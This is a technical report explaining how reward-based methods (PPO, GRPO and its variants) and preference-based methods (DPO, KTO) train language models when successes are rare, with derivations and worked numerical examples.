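# Preference-based and reward-based policy optimisation when feedback is sparse

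## Scores, comparisons and the meanings of sparse feedback

Reward-based and preference-based policy optimisation are two families of methods for training a model on judgements of answers. The model is now usually a large language model that has already learned to predict text, and this later stage, called post-training, trains it to assist users or write programs. A reward-based method learns from a number assigned to each answer, such as 1 or 0 for a program. A preference-based method learns from pairs of answers in which one is judged better than the other. Both need some contrast between better and worse answers, which can be nearly absent on hard tasks because almost every answer is wrong. Researchers call this sparse feedback, though they also use the phrase for several other conditions.

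### One success in a thousand attempts

Take a model that has to repair a faulty function so that all of a project's tests pass, and that manages it about once in a thousand attempts. The text of the task is the prompt, x, and the code that the model writes is its response, y. The model itself is a policy, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. A language model builds that distribution one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole response of T tokens is a product:

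π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The verifier in this example is a program that runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The success rate p is the probability that a response sampled from the current policy scores 1. Here p is 0.001. Because every score is 0 or 1, p is also the policy's average score, which reward-based methods try to raise.

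A pairwise preference consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. A pass/fail verifier can supply such a preference only when one program passes and the other fails. A person can also compare two failing programs, and may prefer the one that has the right idea but misses a single case. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on stored comparisons so that it can score new responses. It is commonly a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of predicting the next token.

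Most methods also hold the policy near a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that is usually the starting point of training. Without that restraint the model could lose other abilities while it chases the score, or drift towards odd text that a reward model happens to overrate. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over the policy's own responses:

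KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose training raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.5 without changing the relative odds among the passing programs or among the failing ones. The divergence is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.76. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the shared goal of preference-based and reward-based methods as the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 and the average score rises by 0.499. Some reward-based work drops the penalty; *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, sets β to zero.

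### From choices to numbers

A reward model learns from choices and puts out numbers, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If a reward model gives 1.5 to a program that fails one test and −0.5 to a program that does not run, the difference is 2 and σ(2) is 0.88, so annotators are predicted to choose the first program in 88% of comparisons. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference. In training, the developer fits the scores to recorded choices by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the stored pairs, as described in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). This raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

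In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) credits Ernst Zermelo with what appears to be the first version of the formula, published in 1929 for chess players. Bradley's own interest came from tests of taste and smell, which have no natural scale of measurement. His version gives each item a positive "worth" w and sets the chance that i beats j at w_i / (w_i + w_j), which is the formula above with r equal to log w. In one taste test of four variants of a product, two variants had fitted worths of 0.519 and 0.108. The formula therefore gives the first a 0.83 chance of beating the second, and tasters preferred it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 0.80. Whether the formula fits judgements of long programs or essays as well is an empirical question.

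A verifier's scores of 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one are not rewards in the Bradley-Terry sense. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those scores would give the passing program only a σ(1 − 0) ≈ 0.73 probability of beating the failing one, when in fact it always does.

### Four conditions that go by one name

**Rare successes.** Comparing attempts at the same task teaches a model little if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this problem with a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from software repositories. The model fixed bugs so rarely that nearly every group of attempts at one task scored all zeros, leaving no differences to learn from. The engineers had already resolved the run's instabilities, but it ended with only about 5% of attempts passing any test and no new ability to fix bugs.

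A 0/1 score is not always sparse in this way. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training on puzzles with success as the only reward. The reward was informative enough on mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often, but gave little useful signal on FlowFree and Sokoban, where the starting success rate was near zero. How rare success is therefore depends on both the policy and the task, and a verifier that is useless at the start of training can become useful later, even if its code stays the same.

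A trainer needs to know p, the probability that the current policy reaches the goal, and counting the rewarded steps in an environment does not measure it. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of an environment's possible transitions that carry a reward. They built a small environment with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, and then disabled up to four unrewarded ones. This raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but a randomly exploring agent reached the goal less often.

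Feedback can be sparse because it arrives late. A program may run to thousands of tokens and receive one score at the end. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* uses "sparse rewards" to mean rewards that are zero at every token until the last. This makes it hard to tell which parts of an attempt deserve credit. *VICT* (2026), which studies agents that take long series of actions, notes that methods often give every action in an attempt the same overall score, whether or not it helped. The SWE-bench run had the same problem, because its final reward could not show which of about ten rounds of commands had mattered.

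Rare successes and late scores often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model whose programs pass the tests half the time still gets only one score, after the whole program is written. Someone guessing a password rarely succeeds but learns the result of each guess immediately. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* removes the delay by treating the complete response as a single action, which leaves no earlier steps to credit, though successes can be as rare as before.

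Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated spatial from temporal sparsity in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent picks a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. When the target is small relative to the agent's starting error, learning time grows exponentially with the square of that error, so starting four effective target sizes away instead of three makes learning more than ten times as slow. The number of time steps hardly affects how long the agent takes to find the target, and only adds a later phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightens its path.

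That is good reason to treat rare successes as the more serious problem, though the model understates the harm done by late scores. Its equations follow the average update over many episodes, so they leave out sampling noise, which causes much of the difficulty with a single late score in practice. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested delayed rewards in a grid game where agents have to cross lasers to reach an exit. They gave an extra reward for each crossing, either immediately or up to four steps late. Every version had the same density of rewards, but the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing.

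**Scarce labels.** In this kind of sparse feedback, there are few judgements, usually because people have to make them. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, estimate that an expert comparison takes five to ten minutes and costs 10 to 30 dollars. They use a small set of labelled pairs to assign provisional labels to a large unlabelled set. A model they trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, consistently did better than strong baselines trained on 10% of it. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) takes a similar approach with a few hundred labelled examples, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tries to choose which pairs are worth labelling.

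The programming task is the opposite case. The verifier can mark a million attempts just by running the tests, but 999 in every thousand marks will be zero. An assistant tuned on 500 human comparisons has few labels, but each one shows which response was preferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses "sparse" in a related sense when it calls binary preferences "informationally sparse", meaning that each conveys little information. A comparison carries at most one bit, but a verifier's mark at p = 0.001 carries only about a hundredth of a bit on average, because the result is nearly always the expected zero.

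A response has thousands of measurable attributes, but the judge may care about only a handful. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who chooses a smartphone by price, camera and interface and ignores the factory's location. This kind of sparsity helps. If only k of d features count, the best achievable error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to k · log(d/k)/n, compared with d/n without that knowledge. For ten relevant features out of a thousand, the numerators are 46 and 1000, constants aside. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people about single features as well as whole examples, and the extra questions helped most when few of the six features affected the reward.

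Using "sparse" for all four conditions invites wrong inferences. Shi and colleagues prove, for a constructed task with two-token responses, that a reward model needs far fewer comparisons than a direct preference method when the true reward is "sparse". Here the word means that few features are relevant, and the theorem assumes a supply of labelled pairs. It does not cover how a policy should find a program that it writes once in a thousand attempts, so it is not a reason to fit a reward model for the failing programmer. Results about one of the four conditions do not carry over to another without a separate argument. The rest of this report is mainly about rare successes, and "sparse feedback" without further qualification refers to them.

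### Three choices inside every method

Comparisons between methods suffer from a similar blurring. "Reinforcement learning against DPO" sounds like one question and contains three.

Policy optimisation methods differ in three ways: whether the policy update uses scores or comparisons, whether the original judgements train a separate reward model or update the policy directly, and whether training is offline, on responses stored in advance, or online, on responses sampled from the policy as it changes.

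| Method | Update uses | Separate reward model | Responses for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | scores | yes, fitted to comparisons | online |
| GRPO with a verifier | scores | no | online |
| Offline DPO | comparisons | no | offline |
| Online DPO | comparisons | optional, as a labeller of new pairs | online |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) here means fitting a reward model to human preferences and then optimising the policy against that model. The second stage has traditionally used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). People provide comparisons, but the policy is trained only on scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The scores can come from a reward model or a verifier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses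 labelled by preference, and its online form needs a person, a verifier or a reward model to label each new pair.

RLHF with PPO and offline DPO differ in every column, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to any one difference. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept more of the set-up fixed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using the same verifier for both methods. GRPO received the verifier's marks as scores, and DPO received them as pairs of one right and one wrong answer. They also varied how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights: never (offline), after every update (online), or at intervals in between. On the benchmark Math500, the starting model scored 47.4%, offline DPO 53.7%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. Training DPO on fresh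 responses added five points, while switching from comparisons to scores changed the result by less than one point, well within measurement error. But the starting model already solved nearly half of these problems, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when p is 0.001.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish offline from off-policy data in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Data is offline if the dataset is fixed, and off-policy if the responses come from somewhere other than the current policy, such as a person, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. A fixed dataset that the starting model wrote is on-policy for the first update and drifts off-policy after that.

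When successes are rare, where the responses come from may matter more than the form of the feedback. Turning the verifier's marks into comparisons does not create any successes. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip every problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and such problems provide no training signal for GRPO either. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, two programs sampled from it will receive different marks in about one pair in 500. A stored pair, however, can include a correct repair written by a human programmer. Zhao and colleagues point out that such outside examples can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce by itself.

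## How reward-based methods turn scores into updates

A verifier, such as a program's test suite, scores a finished response but does not show how the score would change if the model's weights changed slightly. Reward-based methods therefore treat the verifier as a black box and adjust the model's probabilities, making responses that scored well more likely and responses that scored badly less likely.

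### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the model's weights and R(y) for the score of response y. The average reward on a prompt x is

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(y)

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest, is Σ_y R(y) · ∇π(y | x). Nobody can add up a sum over all possible programs. The identity ∇π = π · ∇log π turns it into an average over the policy's own responses, which sampling can estimate:

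∇J = E[ R(y) · g(y) ], where g(y) = ∇log π(y | x)

The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, g(y), is the direction that makes response y more probable. To estimate the policy gradient, a trainer samples responses, multiplies each g(y) by that response's score and averages the results. The trainer then moves the weights a small step in that direction. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single final score multiplies the gradient of every token.

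When a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, failing programs add nothing to this average, but only because the scale starts at zero. If the verifier gave 11 for a pass and 10 for a failure, the expected gradient would be the same, but every sampled response, including the failures, would get a strong push towards higher probability. These pushes would cancel only over a very large sample.

Trainers avoid this by subtracting a baseline b from the score. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

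E[ b · g(y) ] = b · Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

An appendix to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the same proof token by token. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the tokens so far, but not on the token the policy is about to choose. The usual baseline is the policy's expected reward, and the difference R − b is the advantage.

A policy with a single parameter shows when a baseline reduces noise. Suppose it succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that g is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. At p = 0.5 the true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a success contributes 0.5 and a failure 0, so single samples are noisy. With b = 0.5, both contribute exactly 0.25, which removes the noise. At p = 0.001 the true gradient is about 0.001. A success contributes 0.999 without a baseline and 0.998 with b = 0.001, while a failure contributes 0 or almost 0. The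 noise now comes from whether any success was sampled, and this baseline barely reduces it.

### PPO: clipped steps and a learned baseline

Sampling long programs is slow, so a trainer would like to take several steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the responses come from an outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps with the plain policy gradient often changed the policy destructively. Their alternative, PPO, uses the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. For each token with advantage A, PPO maximises

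min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ within the stated limits and ε is typically 0.2. If A is positive, the objective grows as the token becomes more probable, then goes flat once the probability has risen by 20%. If A is negative, it goes flat after a 20% fall. The minimum covers tokens that an earlier step moved the wrong way: for them the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the gradient survives and can pull them back.

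On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not bound the probability ratio or the KL divergence. Clipping also compares the policy with the one that collected the current batch, not with the reference policy, so it slows the policy's movement but does not keep it near its starting point.

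The limits are relative to a token's existing probability, so rare tokens have less room to rise. *DAPO* (2025), the report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01. At ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise its probability ends at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. If each batch raised the first token's probability exactly to the limit, it would need 22 batches to reach 0.5. DAPO raises ε for the upper limit to 0.28, which would reduce that to 16.

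PPO's baseline comes from a second network, the value function or critic, V. It learns by squared error to predict the reward still to come from any partial response. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when the only reward is a final 0 or 1, the correct prediction is the probability that the current policy will finish the response correctly. PPO's options for calculating a token's advantage range from R − V, the final score minus the prediction before the token, to the prediction after the token minus the prediction before it. Under the second rule, a line of code that raises the chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.4 gets an advantage of +0.3 even if a later line breaks the program. An accurate critic would therefore solve much of the problem of late scores.

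It is hard to train an accurate critic at p = 0.001. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) notes that every prefix of a response is labelled with that response's final score, so in 999 responses out of a thousand, every prefix is labelled 0. A critic that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001, and one that always outputs the correct average, 0.001, has an error of 0.000999. Learning which half-written programs are promising could only reduce this remaining error, and the evidence for it comes from about one response in a thousand.

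Besides having few successes to learn from, the critic has a target that moves whenever the policy changes. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated true success probabilities at points within a response by sampling many continuations from each. These probabilities changed sharply between points, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. The paper attributes this partly to near-duplicate updates from neighbouring tokens, and training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response improved the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental, because for some constructed tasks with sparse rewards the value may be too complex for a network to compute in one pass. This is a worst-case argument, and ordinary programming tasks may be easier.

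### GRPO and a group of eight

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. They had two reasons: it is usually about as large as the policy, and a score on the last token alone makes it hard to train for the others. Their method, GRPO, uses the average score of the G responses in a group as the baseline:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token of response i receives the advantage A_i, inside the same clipped objective as in PPO. Suppose that one of eight attempts to repair a function passes the tests:

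- The mean is 1/8 = 0.125.
- The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331.
- The passing program's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65.
- Each failing program's advantage is (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38.

The eight advantages add up to zero. They would be the same if failures scored −1 instead of 0, as they do in DAPO, because the formula cancels any shift or positive rescaling of the scores. A lone success gets a larger advantage in a larger group. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, and in a group of that size one success would get +7.94 and each failure −0.13. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

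The group's average includes the response's own score, although the proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the response, but the effect is small. Leaving the response's own score out of the average gives a valid baseline, known as leave-one-out or RLOO. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that subtracting the full average gives the RLOO advantages multiplied by (G − 1)/G. In the group of eight, the passing program gets 0.875 instead of 1, and each failing one gets −0.125 instead of −0.143. The learning rate can offset this shrinkage because it is uniform. It cannot do the same for division by the standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt.

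### The update as a contrast between successes and failures

For 0/1 rewards the GRPO update has a simpler form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive it for a group with k successes. Let σ be the standard deviation, which equals √(k(G − k))/G, let ḡ₊ be the average gradient of the successes and ḡ₋ that of the failures. Each success has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ) and each failure −k/(Gσ). The update averages advantage times gradient over the group:

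(1/G) · [ k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · ḡ₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · ḡ₋ ] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², the update is

σ · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

In the group of eight, the passing program's gradient has a weight of 2.65/8 = 0.331, and the gradients of the seven failing programs share a total weight of −7 × 0.38/8 = −0.331. The update is therefore 0.331 times the difference between the passing program's gradient and the average gradient of the failing programs.

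In a language model, σ weights the difference between the two average gradients, so the size of the update depends on both σ and that difference. Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is exact for their one-parameter example because the difference there always equals 1.

The derivation covers the first step on a fresh batch and leaves out length averaging. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, keep the clipping and find the same structure, with an objective equal to σ times the gap between the average clipped ratio of the correct responses and that of the incorrect ones. This objective is also a sum over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, which makes GRPO similar to the preference-based methods in the next section. The theory is less settled than the usual account suggests when the responses come from an older policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues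 (2026), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the update with a group-mean baseline without assuming any particular source for the responses.

### Three treatments of the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by σ and uses R − mean(R) as the advantage. This changes the weight on the contrast between right and wrong responses from σ to σ². DAPO keeps the division but discards every group whose responses are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

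| Method | Weight, one success in eight | Weight, four successes in eight | Eight failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0 |
| DAPO | 0.331 | 0.500 | discarded and replaced |

The learning rate can compensate for a difference in overall scale, so only comparisons within a row matter. A group with one success gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a difficulty bias.

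Dividing by a small σ can inflate the advantage of a single response to a nearly decided prompt. A lone success in eight gets +2.65, while each success in an even split gets +1. *What Broke & Why* warns that this inflation leaves contested prompts with little influence, but the evenly split group still has the larger weight overall, so the bias is easy to overstate. In five GRPO training runs with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that 1/σ was on average 17% larger for prompts classed as unlearnable than for easy ones, counting only groups with mixed results.

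For very large groups, Dr. GRPO in effect maximises the success rate p, while GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin(√p), which rises steeply near p = 0 and p = 1. Under GRPO, a small gain in p therefore counts almost 16 times as much at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.5, whereas Dr. GRPO weights the two gains equally.

Dividing by σ does little for a rarely solved prompt when groups are of ordinary size. For the one-parameter policy with groups of eight, the expected update at p = 0.001 is 0.40% of the update at p = 0.5 under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ, and 0.57% under GRPO, which does. At p = 0.001, all eight attempts fail in nearly every group. Those groups give no update, so dividing by σ can amplify only the few that contain a success. The division matters more for prompts that the model solves once in ten or twenty attempts.

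Bay and Yearick tested this in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. They took the starting success rates from Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from step size, since at the same learning rate GRPO's weight is at least twice Dr. GRPO's. The simulation also leaves out any effect that training on one prompt has on the others.

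DAPO was fastest in the simulation but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. However, the simulation seems to have resampled the same hard prompts until they produced a mixed group, whereas the published algorithm moves on to other prompts. The published algorithm therefore fills each batch with usable groups but does not give a prompt at p = 0.001 more attempts. When such a prompt produces a success, it gets the same weight as under GRPO.

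Evidence from language models does not isolate the division by σ either. DAPO added its changes to GRPO one after another on a 32-billion-parameter model. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 with plain GRPO to 50, and the last change, discarding silent groups, raised it from 42 to 50. Dr. GRPO removes the division by σ, but it also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. Under GRPO's length division, each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets an eighth of the downward push that each token in a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets. With both divisions removed, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy, but the experiment cannot show what removing σ contributed.

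None of the three treatments distinguishes a correct answer reached by sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and on a hard prompt the only success may be a guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training a small mathematics model with GRPO on a single hard geometry problem, where the verifier had rewarded a final answer given without reasoning. After 58 steps, the model's average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%.

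### What a silent group contributes

In a silent group, every score equals the group's mean, so every numerator in GRPO's formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set the resulting 0/0 to zero. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are zero without this convention. A group of eight failures or eight successes therefore has no effect on the weights, regardless of how long the responses were. The section after next estimates how often this happens.

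The result depends on using the group as its own baseline. If PPO's critic predicts a success rate of 0.01 for the prompt, as it may, eight failures each get a small negative advantage, at least at the first token. The update then makes the failed responses less likely without identifying any that would work, and many such updates can themselves do harm.

GRPO's full objective has a second part, the KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues put directly into the loss with β = 0.04. It does not pass through the advantages, so it keeps working when they vanish:

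gradient from a silent group = 0 − β · ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term is also zero at the start of training, because the policy and the reference are identical. Later, on prompts where the verifier gives no learning signal, it pulls the policy back towards the reference unopposed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this on 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. Training on them with GRPO produced almost no advantage signal, and the KL term dominated the updates even though its coefficient β was only 0.001.

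RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, token by token. If a trainer did that in GRPO before standardising, eight failing programs would no longer have equal scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn small differences in KL into advantages of ordinary size. DAPO and Dr. GRPO omit the penalty, so a task on which all eight programs fail does not affect that update.

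## How preference-based methods turn comparisons into updates

GRPO takes only scores as input, but when those scores are 0 or 1, its update amounts to a contrast between passing and failing programs. DPO trains directly on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋.

### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the objective that it shares with RLHF:

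maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit into one average:

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = −β · E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator on the right is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Its values do not add up to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

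Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this notation, the objective becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*.

For the programmer that repairs a function once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by e^10, about 22,000. It then divides all probabilities by the partition function Z(x), about 23. The best policy therefore passes the tests 96% of the time. But the formula gives no practical way to build that policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible program.

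DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels:

P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ( β · log( π*(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ) − β · log( π*(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ) )

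Here σ(z), always written with an argument, is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model, not the standard deviation of a group. The cancellation also explains why DPO cannot pair a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to another.

The last step puts the policy in training in the place of π* and fits it to the recorded choices, just as a developer would fit a reward model:

r̂(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

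m = r̂(y₊) − r̂(y₋)

loss = −log σ(m)

Here r̂ is the implicit reward and m is the margin. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each family of such functions contains one member of the form β · log(π/π_ref), so using this form does not limit which preferences or best policies a reward function can produce.

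As Lambert shows in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, a trainer sums the token log-probabilities of each response under both the policy and the reference, then combines the four totals in a few lines of code. The reference never changes, so the trainer can calculate the reference totals in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

The derivation fits a verifier less well than a human judge. A passing program always beats a failing one, so σ(m) should equal 1, which no finite margin m reaches. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, sets a finite target for the margin instead.

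### The weight of a single pair

The derivative of log σ(m) with respect to m is σ(−m), and the reference terms drop out because the reference is frozen. With g(y) again standing for the gradient of a response's log-probability, the gradient of the loss is

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ g(y₊) − g(y₋) ]

A training step moves against this gradient. It makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a weight of β · σ(−m). For β = 0.1 the weight takes these values:

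- **At the start of training**, the policy equals the reference, m is 0 and the weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- **For a pair ranked correctly**, suppose the log-probability of the passing program has risen by 10 and that of the failing program has fallen by 10. The implicit rewards are +1 and −1, m is 2, and the weight is 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.012.
- **For a pair ranked wrongly**, suppose the two changes went the other way. Then m is −2 and the weight is 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.088, more than seven times as much.

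A change of 10 in the log-probability of a thousand-token program changes the probability of each token by only about 1% on average. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weighting, the language model degenerated.

DPO's implicit reward measures change from the reference policy, so it can rank a pair correctly while the policy still favours the worse response. Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain failing program as a certain passing one, and training reduces this to 100 times. With β = 0.1, the margin in implicit reward is 0.1 · ln 10 = 0.23 in favour of the passing program, so the pair is already ranked correctly. The pair's gradient weight has barely dropped, from 0.05 to 0.044. The loss also depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both programs become less probable.

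### KTO: labels without partners

DPO has no use for a marked program that lacks a partner. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for one. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Its data are single responses, each with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". The loss for one response is

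u = β · ( log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − z₀ )

loss = λ_D · (1 − σ(u)) if y is desirable, λ_U · (1 − σ(−u)) if y is undesirable

The trainer chooses the weights λ_D and λ_U. The reference point z₀ plays the role of the rejected response in DPO. In principle it is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, but sampling enough responses to measure it would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and use zero if the average is negative. If training causes a general drift in the policy's outputs, z₀ rises too, and the desirable response gains little.

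KTO pushes a desirable response up, or an undesirable one down, in proportion to β · σ(u) · σ(−u). The product σ(u) · σ(−u) is 0.25 at u = 0, 0.105 at u = ±2 and 0.007 at u = ±5. KTO differs from DPO on badly ranked examples, which get the most weight under DPO and almost none under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the policy from mislabelled data but can also make it underfit examples that are correct and hard to learn. Rare successes avoid this underfitting at the start of training. Even a program with a probability of one in a billion begins at u = 0, because the log-ratio compares the policy with the reference.

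When desirable examples are scarce, the trainer can raise their weight. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to keep λ_D · n_D between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U · n_U. If λ_U is 1, one desirable example to ten undesirable ones gives a λ_D of 10 to 15. One passing program in a thousand attempts gives a λ_D of roughly 1,000 to 1,500. That program would then carry at least half the total weight, which is far outside the range they tested.

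The KTO paper tested the milder imbalance with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It split human preference pairs into desirable and undesirable examples, discarded up to 90% of the desirable ones, and raised λ_D to as much as 13.33. The resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO when GPT-4 judged their outputs. KTO also doesn't seem to depend on its data having come from pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 53.5% after KTO on the same data. With only one response from each pair, KTO still reached 50.0%.

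In those experiments, labels were scarce but the desirable responses already existed, and a response counted as undesirable only because it had lost a comparison. Someone training on hard programming tasks has to find desirable responses first.

KTO does change how failures affect such a trainer. On the first step, with λ_D · n_D equal to λ_U · n_U, the update is again proportional to the average gradient of the successes minus that of the failures, but the averages run over the whole dataset instead of one prompt. Eight failures at the same task do affect the weights, making those eight programs less likely without raising the probability of any particular alternative, much as PPO does when its critic predicts too high a value. If the successes come mostly from easy tasks, the difference between the averages reflects task difficulty as well as code quality.

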